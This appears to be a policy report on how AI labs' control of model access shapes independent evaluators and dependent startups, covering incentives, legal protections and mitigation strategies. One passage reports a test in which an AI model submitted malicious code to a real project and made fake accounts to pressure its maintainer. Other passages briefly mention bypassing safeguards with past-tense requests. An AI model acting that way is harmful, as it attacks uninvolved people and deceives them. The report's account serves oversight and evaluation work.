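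Research on AI evaluators focuses more on their incentives than on how many projects they abandon. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which control the terms whether they pay for a test or only consent to it. The paper also notes that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the labs' staff. These are good reasons to expect self-censorship, but they don't show how much of it occurs.

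In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve documented African evaluation projects and classified who designed each one and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access it needed. Projects that designed their own evaluations without controlling these resources were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers count a project as independent only if, among other things, it can test a model aggressively without risking its access. They worked from documents, so they can't show whether anyone dropped a finding.

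The study by Adan and colleagues shows more clearly what work dependence may prevent altogether. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. Adan and colleagues caution that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test on its own.

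The negotiations over embedded evaluators in autumn 2026 are more direct evidence of pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after both labs had publicly promised editorial independence. The labs were worried about trade secrets, and the measures they discussed included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would give a testing startup with a contract at one lab a reason to refuse work from others.

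The labs disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, noted that Anthropic keeps the right to review and sign off new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. Most startups would be newcomers, so they would have less freedom than METR, at least at first.

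Evaluators have also disclosed limits on what they can publish. METR did so for its November assessment of Anthropic, and Transluce for its pilot at OpenAI. Both evidently felt free to do this, which is evidence against the strongest version of the worry that evaluators censor themselves.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own standard doesn't address these pressures. The standard, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organizations, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are testing, but not whether they recently did or hope to. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR disclosed that one member of the team that assessed Anthropic had been in talks about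 a job there, but the checklist still correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard can't address the hope of future access, which may influence an evaluator today. His examples show ties between evaluators and labs, but they don't show that those ties changed any evaluator's conclusions.

At least one case in AI fits the pattern of retaliation. Midjourney banned Reid Southen twice, and each ban followed critical findings. But Southen was an individual user, and Midjourney is not one of the labs that dominate the market for language models. Ownership and rivalry are better explanations than criticism for the cutoffs of Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI, and for OpenAI's notice to Cursor.

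### Critical reports that appeared anyway

Organizations that need the labs' models do publish unfavorable results. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Epoch also found that the models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

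This was unwelcome news, especially for OpenAI, but it only mildly tested Epoch's independence. Anyone could buy access to both flagship models, so Epoch didn't need a favor from either lab to test them. Reporting that a model is worse than a good employee also does less damage than reporting that it is dangerous or that a lab has misled the public.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, describes a much more serious case. In a test that July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. The institute ran the test with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, a kind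 of access that ordinary customers can't buy. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

This is the best evidence that a tester can depend on a lab's cooperation and still publish a damaging finding about that lab. But because the institute's own test had affected a stranger's project, it probably couldn't have kept quiet.

Between the incident and the report, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). There is no evidence that the refusal was a response to the incident, despite the timing. The institute later tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so any break in its access was short. The refusal shows that even a government body may need a lab's consent to test a model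 early.

Gray Swan is the best counterexample among startups, since it has published poor results for Google, one of its clients. However, it runs the same benchmarks on every model, so no lab can easily complain of being singled out, and a lab that scores well benefits from the comparison. Accusing one client of breaking a safety promise would strain the relationship more.

These reports are limited evidence. They show that criticism is possible, but nobody can count the reports that testers decided not to write. They also come from unusually well-known organizations, so a lab that punished one of them could expect press coverage.

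### The same finding from three testers

Suppose a tester finds that a lab's flagship agent hides failed steps from its users in 4% of long jobs, although the lab has announced that it fixed this problem. The tester used an ordinary API account and signed no confidentiality agreement. The table compares what the tester would risk by publishing this finding if it were a nonprofit, a government institute or a startup that also sells testing to the lab.

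| | Well-known nonprofit | Government institute | Venture-funded startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at risk | Little, if donors pay for its work | None from the lab | Testing contracts, and sales of any product that runs on the lab's model |
| Access at risk | Early or deep access | Voluntary tests before release | Early or deep access, and the API account its product needs |
| Others who might prefer silence | Donors with stakes in AI companies | Its own government | Investors, including labs, and possible buyers |
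| Cost to the lab of cutting it off | Bad press and the loss of a respected evaluator | Bad press and political trouble | Little, unless the startup is well known |
| Gain from publishing | Reputation and influence | Fulfilling its public role | Publicity and perhaps new clients |

The nonprofit can survive without the lab's money, but losing deep access could end its most valuable work. It has some protection because it could publicize the loss. The government institute is the best protected from the lab but the most vulnerable to its own superiors. American officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, to pause its public reports while the government carried out an executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

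Startups have the most to lose from criticizing a lab and the least protection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a startup earns $600,000 a year from testing a lab's models and $900,000 from a product that runs on one of them, and expects a critical report to bring in $60,000 of new business. If losing access would cost it a year of both incomes, or $1.5 million, publishing pays only if the startup puts the chance of a cutoff below 4% ($60,000 divided by $1.5 million). A founder who thinks the chance is 5% has a financial reason to stay silent, even if the lab would never have retaliated. If the product could run on another lab's model, the startup would risk only its testing income, and the threshold would rise to 10%.

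The startup could also publish a milder report that gives the 4% figure but leaves out the lab's broken promise. Suppose this version would bring in $40,000 and reduce the perceived chance of a cutoff from 5% to 1%.

| Choice | New business | Expected loss from a cutoff | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | $60,000 | $75,000 | −$15,000 |
| Milder report | $40,000 | $15,000 | +$25,000 |
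| No report | $0 | $0 | $0 |

On these numbers, publishing the milder report is best for the business. Anyone counting critical publications would then count it as a sign of the startup's independence, even though the startup had left out its most important finding.

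## What the law offers customers and researchers

A startup would have less reason to soften a critical report if a court could stop the lab from cutting it off, or make the lab pay for the damage. US and European law offer only scattered protections. A lab may struggle to win a lawsuit against a customer that breaks its terms, but it rarely has to sue because it can cut off access instead.

### Who owns a model's answers

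In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that labs could enforce many of their terms in court, particularly those that restrict competing uses. US copyright protects only works by human authors, and the Copyright Office has repeatedly refused to register material made just by prompting a model. If anyone owns a model's answer, it is probably the user. The model's weights are also hard to protect, because an automated process sets the numbers and copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation. A lab therefore has little chance of winning a copyright suit against a startup that copied its model's answers.

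The lab can still sue for breach of contract. US courts generally hold customers to online terms if they had reasonable notice of them. But federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims, and courts disagree about when a contract claim is one of these.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a license that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone, so the two are not equivalent. Many courts have followed this reasoning, which favors the labs.

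Another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law preempted its claim. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost the same situation as distillation, where a lab uses a contract to control the copying of text it doesn't own.

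Judge William Alsup used a broader argument in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had sued a company for collecting and selling public posts owned by X's users. Alsup held that enforcing X's terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. Enforcement would override fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission, and restrict material that Congress meant to leave free. Henderson and Lemley argue that competing-use clauses have the same faults. They also object that labs defend training on other people's work as fair use while forbidding others to learn from theirs.

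Other courts may not follow the decision. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) notes that the decision departed from years of case law, and that X might have done better if it had owned the posts. In 2026, Alsup's own court, the federal district court for Northern California, held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's contract claim against Anthropic over the training of AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. Anthropic had argued that it did. The ruling decided only whether the case belonged in federal or state court. Variant's *License to Distill* points out that Anthropic can still argue that copyright law does not preempt its own terms, though this would contradict what it told the court about Reddit's. Variant invests in companies that would benefit from distillation.

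Some lawyers suggest that a lab could rely on trade secret law instead. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes this theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, and the lab makes it available only through controlled access. But a customer sees only the model's answers, and Variant writes that no court has treated answers as a stand-in for the secrets behind them.

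A lab has a much better case against a customer that opened fake accounts or evaded a ban, because the terms against doing so govern conduct rather than copying. Henderson and Lemley similarly expect bans on harmful uses to hold up better than bans on competition. For the products discussed in the section on contracts, this means that a startup that trained a classifier on GPT's answers has respectable arguments against OpenAI's clause, while one that sells a tool for bypassing safeguards has weaker ones, because the lab can say it is protecting the public.

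Negotiated contracts are also easier to enforce. Alsup distinguished standard terms imposed on the public from a bargain between two sophisticated companies. A startup that negotiates a longer notice period may therefore make the competing-use clause in the same contract easier to enforce against it.

### Why labs seldom sue

In 2024, Henderson and Lemley wrote that no developer had tried to enforce its model terms through damages or an injunction. They suggested that labs feared they would lose, or that a win would help the website owners suing them over scraping. But they accepted that a lab can generally refuse access to its model. Suspending an account gets a lab most of what it wants within minutes and leaves the customer to bring any lawsuit.

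If a court declared Anthropic's competing-use clause void after Anthropic had suspended a startup for violating it, the startup might gain a month of service, because Anthropic could still end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. The same ruling would help a startup more against OpenAI, whose 2025 terms don't let it end a contract early without a reason, so the startup could insist on service until the agreed period ended.

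Such a ruling is also unlikely to come from an ordinary customer dispute, since Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to arbitration, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind courts in other cases. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found arbitration clauses in 51% of them, compared with 66% in an earlier study of online terms across other industries. Most of the AI terms also cap damages, require disputes to be heard where the provider is based, and let the provider change the terms at any time.

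Newman and Sawicki recommend that lawmakers void some one-sided terms and consider penalizing companies that use them heavily. They suggest penalties because a void term can still deter a customer who doesn't know it is void. For example, a cautious startup may abandon a product over a competing-use clause that no court would enforce.

### Refusing to deal under US antitrust law

US law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it is a monopolist. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales without a good business reason.

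In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. Verizon had allegedly given rival phone companies poor access to its network, which a telecommunications law required it to share. The Court found no antitrust violation. Verizon had never voluntarily dealt with these rivals, and the Court worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from investing and require judges to set prices.

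The appeals court that covers California defined the exception narrowly in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, and must already sell the same product to similar customers. Its only conceivable reason for ending the arrangement must have been to sacrifice profit now to exclude competition later.

Courts are more suspicious when a company sets conditions on dealing. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a California judge refused to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that had agreed not to compete with it. But in *New York v. Facebook* (2023), a large group of states lost on appeal when they challenged Facebook's rule that outside developers could not use its platform to duplicate its core products. The court noted that developers remained free to build for Facebook's competitors.

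Anthropic's clause resembles Facebook's rule, because it bars customers from building a competing product with Claude but lets them build one with GPT. A lab would take a bigger legal risk if it supplied only customers that promised not to compete at all, or not to buy from other labs. Even then, a customer that sued would have to show harm to competition as a whole, which is difficult when several labs sell similar models.

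### The European tests

EU law also restricts only dominant companies, but it is somewhat more likely to make them deal with other companies. The classic test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. Under that test, refusing access is unlawful if the access is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for it, and the refusal has no objective justification. The newspaper lost because it had other ways to reach readers.

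In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice limited that test in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an app for finding charging stations. The court held that access doesn't have to be indispensable when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use. The company may still refuse if access would threaten the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. A model API is built for outside developers, so a startup would prefer this ruling to *Bronner*, though a lab would probably cite the security exception.

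The table applies the main US and EU requirements to Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf.

| What Windsurf would have to show | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly power (US) or dominance (EU) | It discounted Gemini after losing Claude, which suggests that users preferred Claude | Google and OpenAI sold competing models |
| An earlier voluntary and profitable arrangement (US) | Anthropic had been selling it capacity | Anthropic's margin on those sales is unknown |
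| No legitimate reason for the refusal (US and EU) | Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, which also competed with Claude Code | Anthropic was short of capacity and expected OpenAI to buy Windsurf |
| Indispensable access (EU, under *Bronner*) | Other providers had too little Claude capacity | Users could bring their own keys or choose another model |

Windsurf would have the most trouble proving that Anthropic has monopoly power or dominance, because that is hard to show when a customer can buy a good substitute from another lab. The next problem would be Anthropic's stated reasons for cutting off access, especially in the United States, where Windsurf would have to rule out every legitimate motive.

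A company that tests Claude could argue that no substitute exists, and that the relevant market is therefore access to Claude. US courts rarely accept a single-brand market, but they sometimes do when customers who have already bought a product are locked into its maker's parts or repairs, as the Supreme Court allowed in a 1992 case about Kodak copiers. An evaluation company might use that argument if a lab sold its own testing service and cut off independent testers. The argument would be much weaker if the lab sold no tests, because the lab would have no competing business to protect.

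Germany's competition act is more promising because it extends some duties to companies that aren't dominant if another business depends on them and has no adequate alternative. A business that tests Claude fits that description better than one that makes a code editor, though it would still have to show that the refusal was unfair.

In a recent dispute over API access, the customers were AI companies. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business API, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule during its investigation, and the European Commission opened a case. Authorities can act quickly on API access, but dominance is much easier to establish for WhatsApp, given its position in European messaging, than it would be for any one AI lab.

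### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes fixed duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and so avoids long arguments about dominance. It applies to a list of service types that includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no category for AI models. A chatbot might qualify as a search engine or a virtual assistant, but that would not obviously cover the API that a startup buys.

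Models sold through a cloud provider are closer to being covered by the EU's Digital Markets Act than models sold directly. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers. Designation would be of limited use to a customer that had lost access, because the Act's duty to offer business users fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds. It would not have helped Windsurf, which was buying directly from Anthropic.

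### Switching rights under the Data Act

The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Since September 2025, it has barred providers from requiring more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to switch. The customer can then normally move its data and other digital assets within 30 days. From January 2027, providers can't charge for the switch. These rights extend to customers on free tiers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

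It is unclear whether a model API counts as one of the "data processing services" the Act covers. The definition requires on-demand access to a shared pool of configurable and elastic computing resources. The Commission's guidance of January 2026 excludes music streaming, for example, because the customer is paying for music rather than computing. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that an ordinary chatbot is probably excluded for the same reason, since its user wants answers. But he thinks a business API customer is in substance buying computing, because it sets up its own access, pays by the token and can quickly use more or less. This reading is persuasive, but the guidance isn't binding and the Court of Justice may read "configurable" more narrowly.

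Even if the Act covers model APIs, it gives customers no right to the weights, so a startup that switched providers would still have to leave its fine-tuned models behind.

The bigger gap for a startup that loses access is that these rules offer nothing when the supplier ends the relationship, as The Next Web observed after OpenAI's notice to Cursor. They protect customers that choose to leave. If the Act had applied to Windsurf in June 2025, it would have limited how long Anthropic could delay Windsurf's departure, but it would not have required Anthropic to give Windsurf more than a week's notice.

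Article 13 of the Data Act, which covers terms that one business imposes on another, comes closer to helping. It presumes a term unfair if it lets the stronger party terminate at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, taking into account whether the customer could switch to a comparable service. However, the article applies only to terms about access to data, its use, and related liabilities, so a startup would have to persuade a court that its contract for a model's answers was a contract about data.

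In other markets, EU lawmakers have more directly protected customers who lose access to a service. A 2019 regulation required online marketplaces to give business sellers 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before closing their accounts, with some exceptions. A similar rule for model APIs would have given Windsurf about three more weeks and required Anthropic to give its reasons before the cutoff.

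### Hacking law and model testing

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate it merely by using access they already have for an improper purpose. A tester who jailbreaks a model through a valid account therefore has a good defense, though a lab could argue that the tester wasn't authorized to bypass its safeguards.

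The risk rises after a ban. Variant notes that courts have accepted the theory that returning to a service after losing permission, for example through a fake account, is unauthorized access. A tester who opens a new account after a ban, as Reid Southen did at Midjourney, could turn a contract dispute into a hacking claim. To bring that claim in a civil suit, a lab would have to show at least $5,000 in losses, and courts disagree about which costs count.

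A Ninth Circuit decision of August 4, 2026 may help companies that sell testing tools. Amazon had sued Perplexity over an AI browser assistant that shopped on Amazon through its users' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a lower court barred the assistant in March because Amazon had not authorized it, regardless of what its users had agreed to. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order, holding that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

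By the same reasoning, if a bank ran a startup's red-teaming software through the bank's own account, the bank would be accessing the lab's computers, and the startup might not be. That would reduce the startup's risk under the hacking law, but the lab could still close the bank's account for breaching its terms.

### The refused copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test whether AI systems are trustworthy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research.

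The Copyright Office refused. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, acknowledged that the research was important but said the harm came from companies' control over their online platforms rather than from Section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She suggested that lawmakers or another agency might be better placed to address it.

The refusal was a limited setback for researchers. Henderson and Lemley think a lab would probably lose a Section 1201 case over a jailbreak anyway. Users can defeat some safeguards by putting a request in the past tense, so it is hard to argue that those safeguards effectively control access to a copyrighted work. An exemption would have removed some legal uncertainty, but Perlmutter's reasoning implies that a lab could still have suspended the researcher's account.

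### Evaluators under the EU code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the strongest official protection for testers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but labs can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, those that could pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

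Under the code, labs should use qualified independent evaluators before releasing such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. After release, they should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' written reasoning where available. The exception for models similar to one already shown to be safe also applies after release.

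The code also contains a safe harbor, in which labs promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the lab's disclosure procedure, but the lab can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

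The promise covers technical retaliation, so it addresses account suspensions as well as lawsuits. It doesn't exclude companies that test for profit. But the lab decides how to choose evaluators and how many it needs, and a startup that attacks a model from an ordinary account isn't clearly protected. The safe harbor also doesn't require a lab to choose the same evaluator for its next model.

EU law gives some researchers a firmer right to data from social media. Under the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can demand data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, so a similar right for AI models would probably exclude most startups.

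### Bills in Congress

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The original bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, House committees had passed 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

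By December 2026, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and members of Congress had put forward two other major proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three proposals would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

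A legal duty to undergo audits would strengthen the bargaining position of auditing companies, because labs can now skip any particular outside test but would have to get the audit. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, hopes for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that the government can rely on. Their independence would depend on who chooses and pays them. If the lab does both, auditors that want to be hired again have the same reason to soften their findings as testers do today. Government evaluators would not depend on the lab for income, but their access would not extend to a startup that tests models on its own initiative.

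## What startups do to reduce the risk

No law guarantees a startup access to a closed model, so founders have to arrange their own protection. Most measures involve either switching to another model or getting access to the same model another way.

### Several suppliers behind one gateway

A gateway is software that routes requests from a startup's product to the labs' models. The product sends every request in one format, and the gateway translates it for whichever model the startup has chosen. If that model returns an error or hits a rate limit, the gateway can send the request elsewhere. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams, about 3.5% of requests succeed only after the gateway reroutes them.

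Vercel, which sells a gateway for AI models, argues that for large customers, switching labs is closer to changing a setting than to replacing a vendor. Teams that sent more than 10 million requests through the gateway in April 2026 regularly used an average of 35 models. Surveys suggest that switching is harder. In a survey reported by Marshall (2026) in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, nearly half of respondents, who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and only 13% said almost none. In an IBM survey, about 70% of executives called it difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model, according to クラウド Watch's *経営層の約7割が「主要なAIベンダーやAIモデルを切り替えることは難しい」と回答、IBM調査* (2026).

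During a ten-minute outage, a slightly worse answer from another lab's model is better than an error message. But if the first lab cuts off the startup's access, the second model has to do the whole job indefinitely, with prompts that engineers wrote for the first one. To prepare, a startup has to test its product on both models and repeat the work when either lab releases a new version.

Startups also have to keep the second account active. A startup that spends $20,000 a month with OpenAI and switches to a neglected Anthropic account on the Start tier would reach that account's $500 monthly cap in about 18 hours.

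Most large companies use models from several labs, but they may still depend on one. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies for a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI. They found that 81% were using or testing at least three families of models, yet OpenAI received about 56% of the group's spending. On Vercel's gateway in April, Anthropic received 61% of spending, Google 21% and OpenAI 12%. In Vercel's category of back-office work, Anthropic received 87%. The two groups of customers are very different, and neither set of figures shows how an individual company divides its budget. But a company can easily use cheap models from three labs for sorting and summarizing while relying on one expensive model for the step its customers pay for.

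A gateway helps least when several suppliers fail at once. In the summer of 2026, for example, the US government temporarily restricted the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Losing one supplier also makes a startup more dependent on those that remain. IDC expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic in this way.

### The same model from a cloud provider

Buying the same model from a cloud provider avoids most of the work of switching to a different model. Windsurf tried this in June 2025 but couldn't immediately get enough capacity. In a statement that Cognition now hosts, Windsurf said it expected the shortages to end once more capacity came online. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest, reported that Windsurf quickly found outside providers for the older Claude models but still lacked the new Claude 4 models. Windsurf did not disclose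 how much of its lost capacity it replaced.

A startup can prepare for a cutoff by always sending part of its traffic through a cloud provider. This shows that the connection works, but not that the provider has enough capacity for all of the startup's traffic. If the startup normally sends 20% of its Claude traffic this way and Anthropic cuts off its direct access, the provider would have to handle five times as much within days. The startup can reserve the extra capacity in advance, but it would then be paying for machines that may stand idle.

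About 80% of the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed were comfortable buying directly, up from about 40% in March 2024.

Using a model through a cloud provider doesn't protect a startup when a lab or a government withdraws the model, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. Labs' contracts with cloud providers are mostly secret, so a startup can't know whether a lab could have it cut off there too.

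### Users' own API keys

While OpenAI still planned to leave Cursor, it explained to developers what their own API keys would and wouldn't do. According to OpenAI, a key would keep its models working in Cursor's Chat and Agent features on the developer's own computer. It would not work for:

- autocomplete, which Cursor calls Tab
- Auto, which chooses a model for the user
- agents that run in the cloud or in the background
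- scheduled or triggered automations
- Cursor's command-line tool, API and software development kit

Developers could also connect Cursor to an account with Amazon Bedrock, Azure or a gateway, but with the same gaps. While an OpenAI key is switched on, Cursor also blocks requests to the models it runs on its own infrastructure, such as Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, according to a thread on its forum, *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*. Anyone who wants to use both has to keep switching the key on and off.

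A user's own API key therefore restores the features that respond to a developer's requests, but not much of what runs unattended. Offering this option costs the startup little, but users pay the lab's standard prices on top of their subscription and become direct customers of the lab. OpenAI's instructions also suggested that users could keep using its models in Cursor by installing an extension for Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The extension works with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, while API usage costs extra.

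Having customers supply their own API keys suits startups that sell to developers, who often have an API account already, but it works poorly for startups that sell to customers such as dentists or schoolteachers.

### Open-weight models

The main drawback of replacing a closed model with an open-weight one is lower quality, and estimates of the gap depend on what the test measures.

| Measure | How far the best open-weight models trail |
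|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average for the first months of 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| The same index, best American open-weight model only | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills | 6 to 7 months |

The first row comes from Epoch AI, which put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026) calculated the next two in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by looking up when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1, and Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5. The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

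Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to public questions more easily than to private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Those figures have probably changed since.

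The gap also widens whenever a lab releases a new closed model. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Newer Claude and GPT models had come out in between, though Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests from time to time.

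A three-month lag is tolerable for many products, because their customers were satisfied with the closed models of three months ago. The lag matters more for a code editor whose rivals offer the latest Claude. Price is seldom an obstacle. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Opus 5.5.

Open models' share of enterprise token traffic rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, according to figures from the data company Databricks reported in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). Their share of spending is probably lower, since open models tend to be cheap.

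Few startups own enough hardware to run a large open model, so most would rent it from a hosting company. They would still depend on a supplier, but they could switch to another because any host can offer the same weights. The remaining risks are political. Some clients won't accept a Chinese model, so startups serving them would have to use American open models, which are further behind the closed ones. Governments could also restrict open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

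### A model of one's own

Cursor has trained its own models, including Grok 4.5 with SpaceX. No outside lab can withdraw these models, and Cursor can adapt them and its editor to each other. IDC said in September that the next version, Grok 4.6, had gained meaningful use within Cursor but lacked the track record of the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

Most startups don't have a partner with enormous computing resources, as Cursor did. A more realistic option for them is to fine-tune an open-weight model for one narrow job. Wang and colleagues report that startups often do this, while large companies have moved away from fine-tuning. Unlike a customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service, a startup that fine-tunes an open model keeps the resulting weights.

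Training its own model can also make a startup more likely to lose access. Using a closed model's answers as training data risks breaching the clause in the lab's terms that restricts competing uses, and a startup that trains a general coding model becomes the lab's competitor. A small classifier or search model is less likely to worry the lab.

### Negotiated terms

A startup with enough revenue can ask for a better contract. The best-documented example is Cursor's custom agreement with OpenAI, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice, compared with less than a week for Windsurf. OpenAI still withheld new models from Cursor during that period.

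Both cases suggest contract terms that a startup could seek. A long notice period should cover cuts in capacity as well as termination, because a lab can leave a product without enough capacity while the contract is still in force. The startup should also ask for access to new models on the same day as other customers. A change-of-control clause could apply only to completed sales, not reported ones, and only when the buyer trains frontier models. The founders could then sell to a bank or a retailer without losing their supplier. Such a clause would also have prevented the lab from canceling Windsurf's contract over a sale that never happened, unless the lab had another right to end it.

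Reserved capacity gives a startup little protection if the lab owes only a refund when it fails to deliver, so the startup also needs compensation or a higher cap on liability. In return, the lab will probably want a minimum spend, which makes moving work to a second supplier expensive. The lab may also insist on keeping its power to suspend access for security reasons or when the law requires it, and no contract would have kept Fable running in June.

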